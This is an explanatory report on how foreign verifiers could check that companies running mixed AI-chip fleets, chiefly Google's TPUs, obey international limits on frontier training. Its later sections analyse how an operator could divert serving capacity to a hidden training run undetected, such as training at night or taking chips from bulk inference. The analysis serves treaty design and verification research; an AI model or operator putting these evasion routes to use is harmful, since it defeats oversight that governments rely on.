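# Verifying how companies use their own AI chips when the same fleet serves search, ads and frontier training

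## What would a limit on the use of AI chips require a verifier to know?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells and the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) that Google designs and operates. Companies install thousands of them in data centres, on fast networks that let many chips work on one job. A few companies own very large numbers of accelerators and use them at the same time to answer search queries, choose advertisements, run a chatbot, rent capacity to outside customers, and train new AI models. Such a collection of chips is a mixed fleet.

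Governments that worry about advanced AI might one day agree to limit frontier training but not other uses of AI chips, such as search and ads. Each government would then want to check that the others comply, which would require checking how companies use fleets that do both. The operator is the company that owns and runs the chips, and the verifier is the foreign government or international body that checks on it.

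### Training, inference and FLOP

Current AI models are huge sets of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. Training sets those numbers by repeating three steps. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the model and compare its outputs with the right answers (for a language model, the word that came next in a text). In the backward pass, they work back through the model to compute the gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would have changed the error. In the parameter update, they move each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. When thousands of chips share a job, they have to exchange gradients or other intermediate results in every round, so training needs fast networks.

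Inference is the forward pass alone, with the parameters fixed. Serving is inference that answers requests from users or customers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, a person or a program scores them, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Much of the computation in a reinforcement learning run is therefore inference, which complicates any legal definition of training.

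Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of operations it performs on decimal numbers. By a common rule of thumb, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the backward pass takes about four. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly 6ND FLOP. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, that is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Serving the model requires only the forward pass, so it reaches the same total after 30 trillion tokens. A verifier who knows only how many operations a fleet performed therefore cannot tell whether it was training the model or serving it.

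### Capping chips or limiting their use

A government can restrict computing with a capacity cap, which limits how many AI chips a party may own, or with a use-based limit, which restricts what the chips do but not their number. A verifier can check a capacity cap mostly by finding and counting chips. But the cap affects every use, so a country that gives up half its chips loses capacity to serve users as well as to train models. A state whose companies depend on search and advertising, and whose citizens rely on AI assistants, has an obvious reason to prefer a use-based limit, because those services keep running.

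Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. Even so, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, their paper on this choice, would let countries keep their AI chips if they accept monitoring, which gives them a reason to join. The proposal is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspections allow countries without nuclear weapons to keep nuclear materials for peaceful purposes.

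A drawback of limiting how AI chips are used, while leaving them intact, is a short breakout time, meaning the time between a state's decision to break the rules and its success. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. With the chips intact, it might need very little time. MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier verification research points out that most chips that run AI can also train it, so a verifier would have to check a state's claim that its chips do only inference.

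### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to report the run in advance, open its code and data to inspection, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training of an already trained model, and the draft treats all new training of models that predate the agreement as post-training. A company with a mixed fleet could therefore keep serving its present assistant but could not improve it by much.

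These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models openly released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues call their limits best guesses and deliberately set them low because better algorithms keep raising what a given amount of computing can produce.

Under the draft, monitoring covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The permitted methods include resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, declarations by the operator, and repeat runs of declared work. If these methods don't give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. On a mixed fleet, this means the operator must shut down search and assistants, which the use-based limit was meant to spare, whenever the verifier cannot tell them from training.

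Scher and colleagues leave inference largely unrestricted because, in August 2025, models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence merely by running. They concede that a model dangerous in use would call for controls on inference as well, and that these would be more invasive. Their judgement is less secure now that the British government has warned, in November 2026, that AI development might soon involve little or no human work. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) covers inference from the start, proposing an international agency that oversees both the training and the running of AI and sets limits on computation.

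### Who is calling for limits

Official proposals so far are milder. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would have four guardrails: AI that people can control and correct, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and use for public benefit. None of these would limit chips or training. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that the effort also needs support from Washington and Beijing.

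Within the industry, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a September essay calling for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly. In November, he revealed a training delay at Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Axios). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five principles for legislation in Amodei's second essay, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself and evaluators who work inside a company with the same access as employees. Those evaluators probably come closest to telling an outsider what a company's chips are doing.

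Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes and disputes this view in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants developers to pause and governments to negotiate an international slowdown, and it names the MIRI draft as one possible deal.

### The verifier's two tasks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, sets out what a verifier would have to establish if governments signed such an agreement. Under its scheme, the operator first declares, confidentially, what its large clusters did. The verifier then has to confirm that the declarations are accurate, that the declared uses are within the rules, and that no large use went undeclared.

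Both tasks are necessary because an operator can cheat in either way. It can label a training job as serving. Or it can report all its serving honestly and say nothing about a training run on other chips in the same fleet, and then no amount of checking the declared jobs will expose it. Undeclared use could also take place at a secret site, but that possibility drops out if the verifier already knows how many chips exist and where they are. Baker and colleagues add that a rational cheat picks the route with the lowest chance of detection, so the whole arrangement is about as strong as its weakest check. (They note an exception: a cheat could also spread a violation thinly over several routes.)

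Ruling out undeclared use means accounting for the whole fleet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the argument an operator would make: here is a checked record of what the chips did, and too few chip-hours remain for a violation. How few is too few depends on the threshold. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about 280,000 chip-hours. A fleet equal to 100,000 H100s, about the size of one very large data centre, supplies 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. At the same speed, runs of different sizes would take up these shares of it:

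| Size of hidden run | Chip-hours | Share of the fleet's 90 days | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 28,000 | 0.013% | 28 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 280,000 | 0.13% | 12 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.8 million | 1.3% | 4 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 28 million | 13% | 3 years |

To rule out a single run of 10²⁴ FLOP by subtracting known uses, the verifier must account for more than 99.8% of the fleet's time. Time lost to idle chips, failures and restarts could easily exceed the remaining margin, which shrinks further as the fleet grows. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the verifier could leave a tenth of the hours unexplained and still rule out a violation within the quarter, so the choice of threshold may matter as much as the quality of the instruments.

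The two proposals also address different scales of use. Baker and colleagues aim their methods at "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for multiple months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the MIRI draft's limit for training and a hundred times its limit for post-training. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. An alternative to subtraction would be to confirm that a block of chips is physically unable to join a large training run, in which case the verifier would have much less need to know how those chips were used.

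### When the operator owns the chips

Many AI developers rent their computing, and an influential proposal would use cloud providers to oversee them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the provider a role like that of a bank under money-laundering law. The provider would secure the models in its care, record how much computing each customer used, verify that a customer's work matches its description, and cut off customers who break the rules. Suppose a developer reports training several small models when it is really training a single large one that the rules require it to report. The provider knows which machines the customer had, for how long, and often how much data passed between them, so it can check the report against this information and alert the regulator. It also has its own reason to measure usage accurately, because it charges customers for what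 they use.

When Google trains a model on its own TPUs, that second party is missing. There is no outside customer to identify or report, and no one who could refuse the job has a separate interest in refusing it. Google controls the scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to machines), the network and the logs. Much of the technical data that Heim and colleagues rely on still exists, because any operator has to keep track of its machines, but the same company produces and stores it, and could alter it.

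Heim and colleagues anticipated this problem. They say that a company cannot escape the rules by calling its usage internal, and they name Google as a developer that builds data centres for its own products. They warn that such arrangements create "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". A single firm can also report falsely without a second company's agreement. Heim and colleagues propose extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, rules that keep the computing business sufficiently independent of the AI business.

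When a company runs its own chips, the lack of a separate cloud provider is a large loss for a domestic regulator but a smaller one for a foreign verifier, which could never have relied heavily on the provider. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheats include well-resourced states, and a government that wanted to hide a training run could put pressure on a provider as well as on a developer. China would have little reason to accept an American cloud company's word about an American laboratory. Even so, a separate provider would add a second set of records, which a cheat would have to falsify consistently with its own. On a mixed fleet, a second set exists only for the capacity rented to outside customers, such as Anthropic, which Heim and colleagues list as a Google Cloud partner. For the rest of the fleet, the verifier has to start from the operator's own records and find independent evidence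 for them.

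## What runs on a company's own mixed fleet?

Google is the clearest example of a mixed fleet. It uses its TPUs for Search, YouTube and advertising, for training its Gemini models, and for cloud customers, some of whom build rivals to Gemini. Its engineers have described in some detail how these uses share the machines, but they give few figures.

### Training, bulk inference and serving

*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, a 2026 conference paper by Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues at Google, divides the work on the company's TPUs into training, bulk inference and real-time serving. Training needs the most arithmetic and many chips working in parallel. In bulk inference, a model processes a large body of data with nobody waiting, so total output matters most. In real-time serving, a user is waiting, so engineers try to keep delays short. The paper covers only Google's internal work,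 not cloud customers' work on rented TPUs.

Bulk inference is awkward for a verifier because it is inference but need not serve any users. Wongpanich and colleagues mention that some of it now involves distillation, in which a large "teacher" model produces outputs (inference) and a smaller "student" model learns from them (training). Bulk inference has also come to look more like training from the outside. It used to consist mostly of small jobs in which each chip held a complete copy of the model. Newer models are too big for that, so engineers spread them over several chips, which have to exchange data.

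Jobs on the fleet range from a single TPU to several pods. Google links 64 TPUs into a cube and joins many cubes with optical switches to make a pod, so a job on several pods uses thousands of chips. Over one year, "extra-large" jobs took up a growing share of the fleet, and Wongpanich and colleagues write that the allocation of TPUs "can shift dramatically over the course of just one year". Such shifts make it harder to detect a hidden training run by comparing this year's activity with last year's, because ordinary growth at Google produced the same move from many small jobs to a few huge ones that a hidden run would.

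Wongpanich and colleagues chart some trends for samples of the fleet, but they don't give the percentages of the fleet used for training, bulk inference and serving, and they say they "cannot provide specifics" beyond their examples. Google clearly has the numbers, since its engineers can break down the fleet's performance by type of chip, model design, product area and kind of work. They also track how long each job held all the chips it needed and how much of its progress it saved. They collect this data to waste less chip time, but it is close to the record a verifier would ask for.

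### Advertising trains models too

Advertising, which a use-based limit should seemingly leave alone, involves training models as well as running them. When someone types a query, a model scores the candidate ads before the page loads, and Google trains such models on the same kind of chip that runs them. *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation and Auction Scoring* (Kurian, Sardashti et al., 2025) reports that Google trains thousands of ad models a year on TPUs, for many different teams. Some of the models recommend ads, for instance by predicting whether a user will click or buy, and others score ads for the auctions in which advertisers compete for space.

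Unlike language models, these models have most of their parameters in embedding tables, which are lookup tables that turn a feature, such as a word in a search query, into a list of numbers. A model has hundreds of these tables, ranging from 64 rows to 300 million, and together they can fill hundreds of gigabytes to terabytes of memory. The lists then pass into a small, ordinary neural network. This network has 50 million to 300 million weights in the five representative models that Kurian and colleagues studied, which account for more than half of their production workload.

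For each training example, the chips look up only a few rows in each table, so an ad model with billions of parameters can need little arithmetic. If the chips use each of 300 million network weights once per example, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter gives about 2 billion operations per example. For a language model with 100 billion parameters, the same rule gives 600 billion operations per token.

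Training an ad model has two stages. Initial training covers many months of past data and typically occupies 64 to 256 chips for a couple of days. The model then keeps training on new data as they arrive, because users' preferences and advertisers' stock change quickly. This second stage usually uses only 1 to 4 chips. The system periodically saves a copy of the model and starts the next round (Kurian and colleagues give the example of an hour). A training job of this kind can last for months.

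A rule that banned every change to a model's parameters would therefore apply to Google's advertising as well as its frontier research, while a rule based on the size of training runs would mostly exempt the advertising. A TPU v4, the chip in Kurian and colleagues' tests, performs at most about 275 trillion operations a second, so 256 of them running at full speed for two days perform 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Real jobs run below peak speed, so a typical initial training run would fall near or below 10²² FLOP, the size under which the MIRI draft requires no permission. But a thousand runs of 1.2 × 10²² FLOP would total more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a verifier who saw only the total could not tell them from one very large run.

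The advertising system also increasingly uses large language models. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors in July 2026 that the company was speeding up the use of Gemini across its entire ads infrastructure, according to the transcript in AllMind's *Q2 2026 Alphabet Inc Earnings Call* (2026). For example, Gemini helps find relevant ads for long, detailed searches. An "advertising" entry in a company's declaration could therefore cover training and serving small models, as well as running the same family of large models that answers chatbot users.

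### Who gets the chips

On the July call, an analyst asked how Google divides its TPUs. According to Techzine's *Google prioritizes AGI over cloud customers*, chief executive Sundar Pichai answered that Google first allocates the capacity it needs to stay at the forefront of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It then divides the rest among Search, YouTube and Google Cloud. Within Cloud, capacity goes mainly to Google's own platforms for building and using AI, such as Vertex AI and Gemini Enterprise, and to other strategic services.

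Pichai described the same order in an October podcast interview. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026), frontier research at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, gets computing capacity first, even though this means "forgoing short-term revenues". Supply is tight because Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead, so its 2026 capacity reflects choices Pichai made in 2024. New customers would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027.

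So a limit on frontier training would restrict Google's first priority for its chips while permitting the lower ones. That makes compliance cheaper in one way, since customers are waiting for any chips freed from training. But Google turns away paying customers to do more frontier training, which shows how much its management values it, so a verifier should probably expect a strong temptation to divert chips.

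Although DeepMind has first call on the chips, Bloomberg reported earlier in 2026 that Google's AI researchers, some of them at DeepMind, were competing for computing power that the company was also selling to Anthropic and Meta. The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* repeats the report and adds that Google did not dispute it. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, described an internal market in which managers' seniority decides who gets chips.

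This is compatible with what Pichai told investors if the flagship training runs get the chips they need and the smaller experiments don't. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, has said that researchers "need a lot of chips" to test new ideas at a big enough scale. These experiments are a large use of the fleet that is neither a consumer product nor a frontier training run, and some may well be big enough to need permission under the MIRI draft.

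Google was still short of computing power at its latest earnings call, on 28 October 2026. According to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a translated transcript on the Chinese portal NetEase, Pichai told investors that use of Argon, the first Gemini 4 model, was growing fast despite the shortage. Google planned to use more computing from other companies in the last quarter of the year. At the same time, it was selling complete TPU systems for customers to install in their own data centres and expected those sales to rise sharply in 2027.

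Google runs some of its work on machines that another company owns, and some TPUs sit in buildings where Google does not decide what they do. This makes it harder to say which chips belong to Google's fleet. A verifier who knows where every chip is would still have to find out who controls each one.

### How big the fleet is

According to The Next Web, Google's deal with Anthropic covers five gigawatts of TPU capacity over five years, with access to up to one million Ironwood chips, the seventh TPU generation. Even if each chip were only as fast as an Nvidia H100 (Ironwood is faster), this one customer's allotment would supply ten times the chip-hours of a fleet of 100,000 H100s. A hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use about 0.013% of the allotment's chip-hours over 90 days, and Google's whole fleet is larger still.

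Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports its models' work in tokens. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) reported about 22 billion tokens a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. By the October call, the figure was nearly 32 billion, about double that of half a year earlier. These figures cover only Google's model APIs, through which developers and businesses send requests to its models, and exclude consumer use. In July, the Gemini app had 950 million monthly users, and AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, had more than a billion.

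While this traffic was growing, Pichai announced in the July remarks that Google had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", for Gemini 4. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training a language model. Argon came out about twelve weeks later. Anyone who saw only the fleet's total activity rise that summer could not have told how much of the increase came from traffic and how much from training.

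### Other companies' chips

Meta has kept its uses further apart than Google. It designed its in-house accelerator, MTIA, for the ranking and recommendation models behind its feeds and ads, and it trained its Llama language models on Nvidia GPUs. The type of chip is therefore some evidence of the type of work, but Meta's deal for Google's TPUs weakens that evidence because TPUs are good at both kinds of work.

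Amazon named its Inferentia and Trainium chips after the jobs it meant them to do, but Trainium now does both. Anthropic trains its Claude models on Trainium, and Amazon also uses the chip to serve models to cloud customers. Microsoft presented Maia 200, the second generation of its own accelerator, as an inference chip in January 2026, but the company also runs very large numbers of Nvidia GPUs that can train or serve. Outside customers have done much of the frontier training at both companies, Anthropic at Amazon and OpenAI at Microsoft, and those customers have a second set of records for that part of the fleet. But Amazon and Microsoft also train their own models, and for that training a verifier faces the same difficulty as at Google.

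The same difficulty arises in China. Baidu and Alibaba both design accelerators, run large consumer businesses and cloud services, and train their own language models. If the United States and China signed an agreement, each would have mixed fleets to inspect in the other country.

### What outsiders cannot work out

None of these sources shows how much of Google's fleet trains models and how much serves them. Wongpanich and colleagues withhold those figures. Pichai gave an order of priority but, as EconoTimes points out, did not say how much computing goes to research.

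One might try to work backwards from the token counts. If the API traffic needed a known number of chips, an outsider could subtract it from the total and see what was left. The rule of two operations per parameter for each token gives the arithmetic, but many current models use only some of their parameters for any one token. At 32 billion tokens a minute, the result depends heavily on how many that is:

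| Parameters used per token | Operations per minute | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | H100s needed, at half of peak 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 26 hours | 11,000 |
| 100 billion | 6.4 × 10²¹ | 2.6 hours | 110,000 |
| 1 trillion | 6.4 × 10²² | 16 minutes | 1.1 million |

Google does not publish the sizes of its Gemini models, which alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of a hundred. Serving also tends to run well below half of peak speed, because chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory, so the true number of chips could be several times higher. Reusing stored results for text the model has already processed would lower that number. Even in the top row, Google's API traffic involves as much arithmetic every 26 hours as the largest training run the MIRI draft would allow.

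A breakdown by business would not separate training from inference either, because one business can do both. Google Cloud rents TPUs to Anthropic, which uses them both to train Claude and to serve it. Search and advertising train models as well as run them. DeepMind's share could include a good deal of inference, since reinforcement learning and distillation both depend on it. An outsider would need the split by kind of work within each business, and even Google may know that only roughly for the chips it rents out.

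Google's management sees much more than the public does about how chips are used for Google's own work. Pichai has described spending an hour every week making detailed decisions about who gets TPUs, using data on each project's and team's usage.

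## How quickly can serving capacity be turned over to training?

To divert chips from serving to a hidden training run, an operator has to free them, connect them into one large machine, and keep that machine running until the model is ready. Google does the first two steps many times a day, and they probably take minutes to hours. A large training run takes days to months, so most of the time a verifier has to notice a diversion is during the run.

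### Cubes, pods and mirrors

Google's most detailed account of its system, *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024), covers an older chip, TPU v4. A TPU v4 pod has 64 cubes, or 4,096 chips. Each cube is one rack of 16 machines with four chips each, and fixed wiring joins its chips into a 4 × 4 × 4 block. Each cube also has 96 optical links running from its faces to 48 switches that serve the whole pod. Tiny mirrors inside each switch steer light from one fibre to another. Turning the mirrors changes which cubes are connected, so Google can join more or fewer cubes into one system without moving cables.

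Earlier pods had fixed wiring throughout. A large job on a TPU v3 pod needed an unbroken block of working chips, so a faulty machine or a small job in the middle could block it. On a TPU v4 pod, switches can connect any free cubes, even if they aren't next to one another. Google added the switches to cope with faults and waste less capacity, and they make up less than 5% of a pod's capital cost. They also removed a physical obstacle to diverting capacity from serving to training, because a training job can use whichever cubes the serving jobs leave free.

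The newer Ironwood uses the same design on a larger scale, with 144 cubes, or 9,216 chips, in a pod (Vasudev and Pichika, *Cluster-level reliability for trillion-parameter models on TPUs*, 2026). According to Google's *Ironwood* (2025), it is the company's first TPU designed specifically for inference, but customers can also use it for training. Chip-conference slides by Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (*Ironwood*, 2025) list large-scale pre-training among its uses.

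### Reassigning a block of chips

Zu and colleagues explain how Google launches a large training job. When other work occupies the chips, the sequence goes like this:

1. An engineer requests a block of chips of a certain size and shape. Borg, Google's scheduler, queues the request and then picks suitable cubes.
2. If too few cubes are free, Borg stops lower-priority jobs or moves them elsewhere. Engineers call this preemption.
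3. A program called the Pod Manager works out which cubes have to be neighbours. It then commands the optical switches to make any connections that don't already exist.
4. Borg sends the job's software to the chosen machines. Each machine runs a small test job and checks the quality of its links. If one fails, Borg picks other cubes.
5. Network software maps the new arrangement and sets the routes by which data will travel between the chips.
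6. A compiler translates the training program into instructions for that arrangement of chips.
7. The job loads its latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training, and continues from there.

None of this is unusual on Google's fleet, so a verifier who knew only that the mirrors had moved would learn very little. Users submitted thousands of training jobs a day to its TPU v4 pods, and the switches in each pod made many tens of thousands of changes a day. Joining all 64 cubes of a pod into one machine takes 3,072 connections (64 on each of the 48 switches), so 30,000 changes would rewire the whole pod about ten times. Some of the changes don't involve a new job, because very large runs also cause them when they restart after a fault.

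### Minutes or hours?

Google has published times for only some parts of this sequence. Zu and colleagues report that the mirrors switch in milliseconds. Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy chart the power drawn by a large pre-training run, labeling the delay when the job is rescheduled "minutes" and the length of the job "~months". The chart is only a sketch, with placeholders such as "xx MW" for the power figures, and it shows a training job restarting with its software and data already in place. Google has not said how long it takes to stop serving users on a block of chips and start training a new model there.

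We have to estimate how long the remaining steps take. Most user requests finish within minutes, and other sites could take new requests if they had room. Loading the checkpoint should also be quick. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 15 terabytes, including the extra values that training stores for each parameter. That is less than 2 gigabytes per chip on an Ironwood pod. Compiling the program can take a while, but Wongpanich and colleagues mention that engineers can do it in advance on ordinary processors and store the result.

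A fully prepared operator that needs only one pod could plausibly switch it from serving to training in about an hour, and a day would be more than enough. An operator that had never trained a large model on those chips might need weeks to get its software working well, but it could do most of that work beforehand, partly in small runs that the agreement allows. A cautious verifier should probably assume that a prepared operator can start almost at once.

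### What slows a conversion

If a machine fails while serving, the operator loses one copy of the model and sends its requests to another. A conventional training job, however, can't start until it has every chip it asked for, and a single failed machine interrupts the whole job. Zu and colleagues report that 0.08% of TPU machines fail on an average day, or almost one a day in a TPU v4 pod of 1,024 machines.

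An operator therefore needs more cubes than it trains on. Vasudev and Pichika calculate that at least 130 of the 144 cubes in an Ironwood pod are healthy and connected for 95% of the month, and at least 125 for 99% of it. An operator could therefore count on about 8,000 chips per pod for a hidden run. Newer software also helps a run survive faults by swapping out failed machines without a full restart.

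The chips' location also matters. Users want quick answers, so the scheduler sometimes has to place serving jobs near particular locations. Wongpanich and colleagues point out that a training job needing thousands of chips may never start if the free chips are scattered across clusters. Google also offers Ironwood to cloud customers in pods of only 256 chips. An operator can join cubes from several pods over the ordinary data-centre network, and Google advertises software that combines hundreds of thousands of Ironwood chips. But this network is slower than the links inside a pod, so a few full pods on one site are more useful for a large run than the same number of chips in many small groups.

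The chips also need ready access to the training data. Wongpanich and colleagues list the location of stored data among the factors that affect scheduling. This is probably a minor obstacle for text, because 10 trillion tokens take up about 40 terabytes at four bytes each, and the operator could copy them to the site in advance. Large video collections would be harder to move unnoticed.

Harm to the business may be a stronger limit. Taking chips from real-time serving makes answers slower or forces the operator to turn users away, and cloud customers would complain if they lost capacity they had paid for. An operator that wanted to avoid attention would take chips from bulk inference or research experiments, where nobody outside the company is waiting for results. Google's scheduler, Borg, tends to evict medium-sized jobs, since very large ones take a lot of resources to restart and very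 small ones soon finish anyway. A hidden run that Borg handled like any other very large job would get the same protection.

### Spare capacity at night and in reserve

An operator might not have to displace existing jobs to free chips for training. Demand for real-time serving rises and falls with users' habits, so chips that handle the evening peak have less to do before dawn. Wongpanich and colleagues say Google may also deliberately leave some machines underused so that high-priority jobs can start quickly. Vasudev and Pichika suggest filling the cubes that a big training run doesn't need with inference, experiments and tests, so serving and training can share a single pod.

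A patient operator could train only at night, when serving needs fewer chips, without users noticing. It would save a checkpoint each morning, return the chips to serving, and resume the next night.

Google doesn't publish how far its traffic drops at night, so it is unclear how much capacity is free for training then. There may be little. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarises an estimate from May 2026 that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity for inference, and Google says it is short of computing power. Bulk inference can also wait until night, so Google has good reason to fill the quiet hours with it already. If it does, a night-time training run would delay bulk inference, which is easier to postpone than search.

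### How long the training takes

Once the chips are ready, a simple formula gives the length of the run:

days = FLOP target ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)

A full pod of 9,216 Ironwood chips would need 68 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP if the run achieved 40% of the chips' peak speed, a plausible utilisation for a large run. Google states a peak of 4,614 trillion operations per second for each chip, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁵. At 40% utilisation, the pod would perform about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a day (86,400 seconds).

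With 38,000 chips, slightly more than four pods, the same run takes about 17 days. That is a small part of a large fleet: Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the number of TPUs that Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000. Other combinations give these times:

| Ironwood chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (one small pod) | 24 days | 8 months | 7 years |
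| 640 (ten cubes) | 10 days | 3 months | 2.7 years |
| 9,216 (one full pod) | 16 hours | 7 days | 68 days |
| 38,000 | 4 hours | 40 hours | 17 days |
| 100,000 | 1.5 hours | 15 hours | 6 days |

The times of a few hours are optimistic, since it is hard to keep tens of thousands of chips busy on a small model. Still, scattering the chips is a much better defence against a run of 10²⁶ FLOP than against one of 10²⁴, the ceiling in the MIRI draft agreement, which a single 256-chip pod could reach in less than a month. Limiting training to nights would not help the verifier much, because 38,000 chips working eight hours a night would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 50 nights.

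Utilisation can change these numbers considerably. Wongpanich and colleagues cite a 2022 result in which a language model with 500 billion parameters reached 72% utilisation on 1,024 TPUs. At that rate, one Ironwood pod would need 38 days for 10²⁶ FLOP, though the rate is harder to sustain on more and faster chips. The researchers also observed that programs may run inefficiently on a new chip until engineers adapt the software to it. At 20% utilisation, the pod would need 136 days.

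The precision of the arithmetic matters as much. Google's peak figure for Ironwood is for FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits. Developers can also train in BF16, a more precise but slower 16-bit format. On TPU v5p, an earlier training chip, 16-bit arithmetic has half the peak speed of 8-bit arithmetic, according to The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor*. If the same is true of Ironwood, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes twice as long in BF16 as in FP8. A verifier who assumed BF16 would then expect a hidden FP8 run to take twice as long as it did. A treaty that counted operations without naming a format would also give developers a reason to prefer BF16, since each operation is more precise.

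Differences between chip generations are larger still. Wccftech (2025) gives peak speeds of 275 trillion operations a second for TPU v4, 459 trillion for TPU v5p and 4,614 trillion for Ironwood. Part of the last jump comes from comparing 16-bit with 8-bit arithmetic, but most of it is real. At 40% utilisation, a full pod of each kind would need these times:

| Pod | Chips | Format | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
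|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 4,096 | 16-bit | 26 days | 7 years |
| TPU v5p | 8,960 | 16-bit | 7 days | 23 months |
| Ironwood | 9,216 | 16-bit (assumed half of 8-bit speed) | 33 hours | 136 days |
| Ironwood | 9,216 | 8-bit | 16 hours | 68 days |

A verifier enforcing a training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could concentrate on the newest chips, at least at first. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, the verifier would need to watch even a single pod of TPU v4, a chip Google has used since 2020.

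### How much training current models need

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would not stop a company from training most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of them took less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many took considerably less (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN adds that Anthropic has confirmed that the figure includes post-training, and calls it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

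That may be too pessimistic, because "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models used more, perhaps 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in BF16, and that the one it plans to start in January 2027 could take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. Ironwood runs BF16 at half its 8-bit speed, so these runs would occupy 38,000 chips for about 100 and 500 days, respectively. If the most dangerous capabilities appear only in models of that size, a verifier has much longer to detect the training. But Nesov is an outsider, and Anthropic says outsiders have tended to guess too high.

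Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss quite capable models, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for domestic rules on large developers, even though it expects the change to affect it more than most other developers. If an international agreement set its limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, a verifier would have only a week to catch a run on one Ironwood pod.

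Any fixed limit also weakens over time, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated this gain at about sixfold a year. If it continued, a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today would require 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two. One Ironwood pod would need 68 days to train it now, 11 days next year and less than two days the year after. In about two and a half years, the run would fit under the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP.

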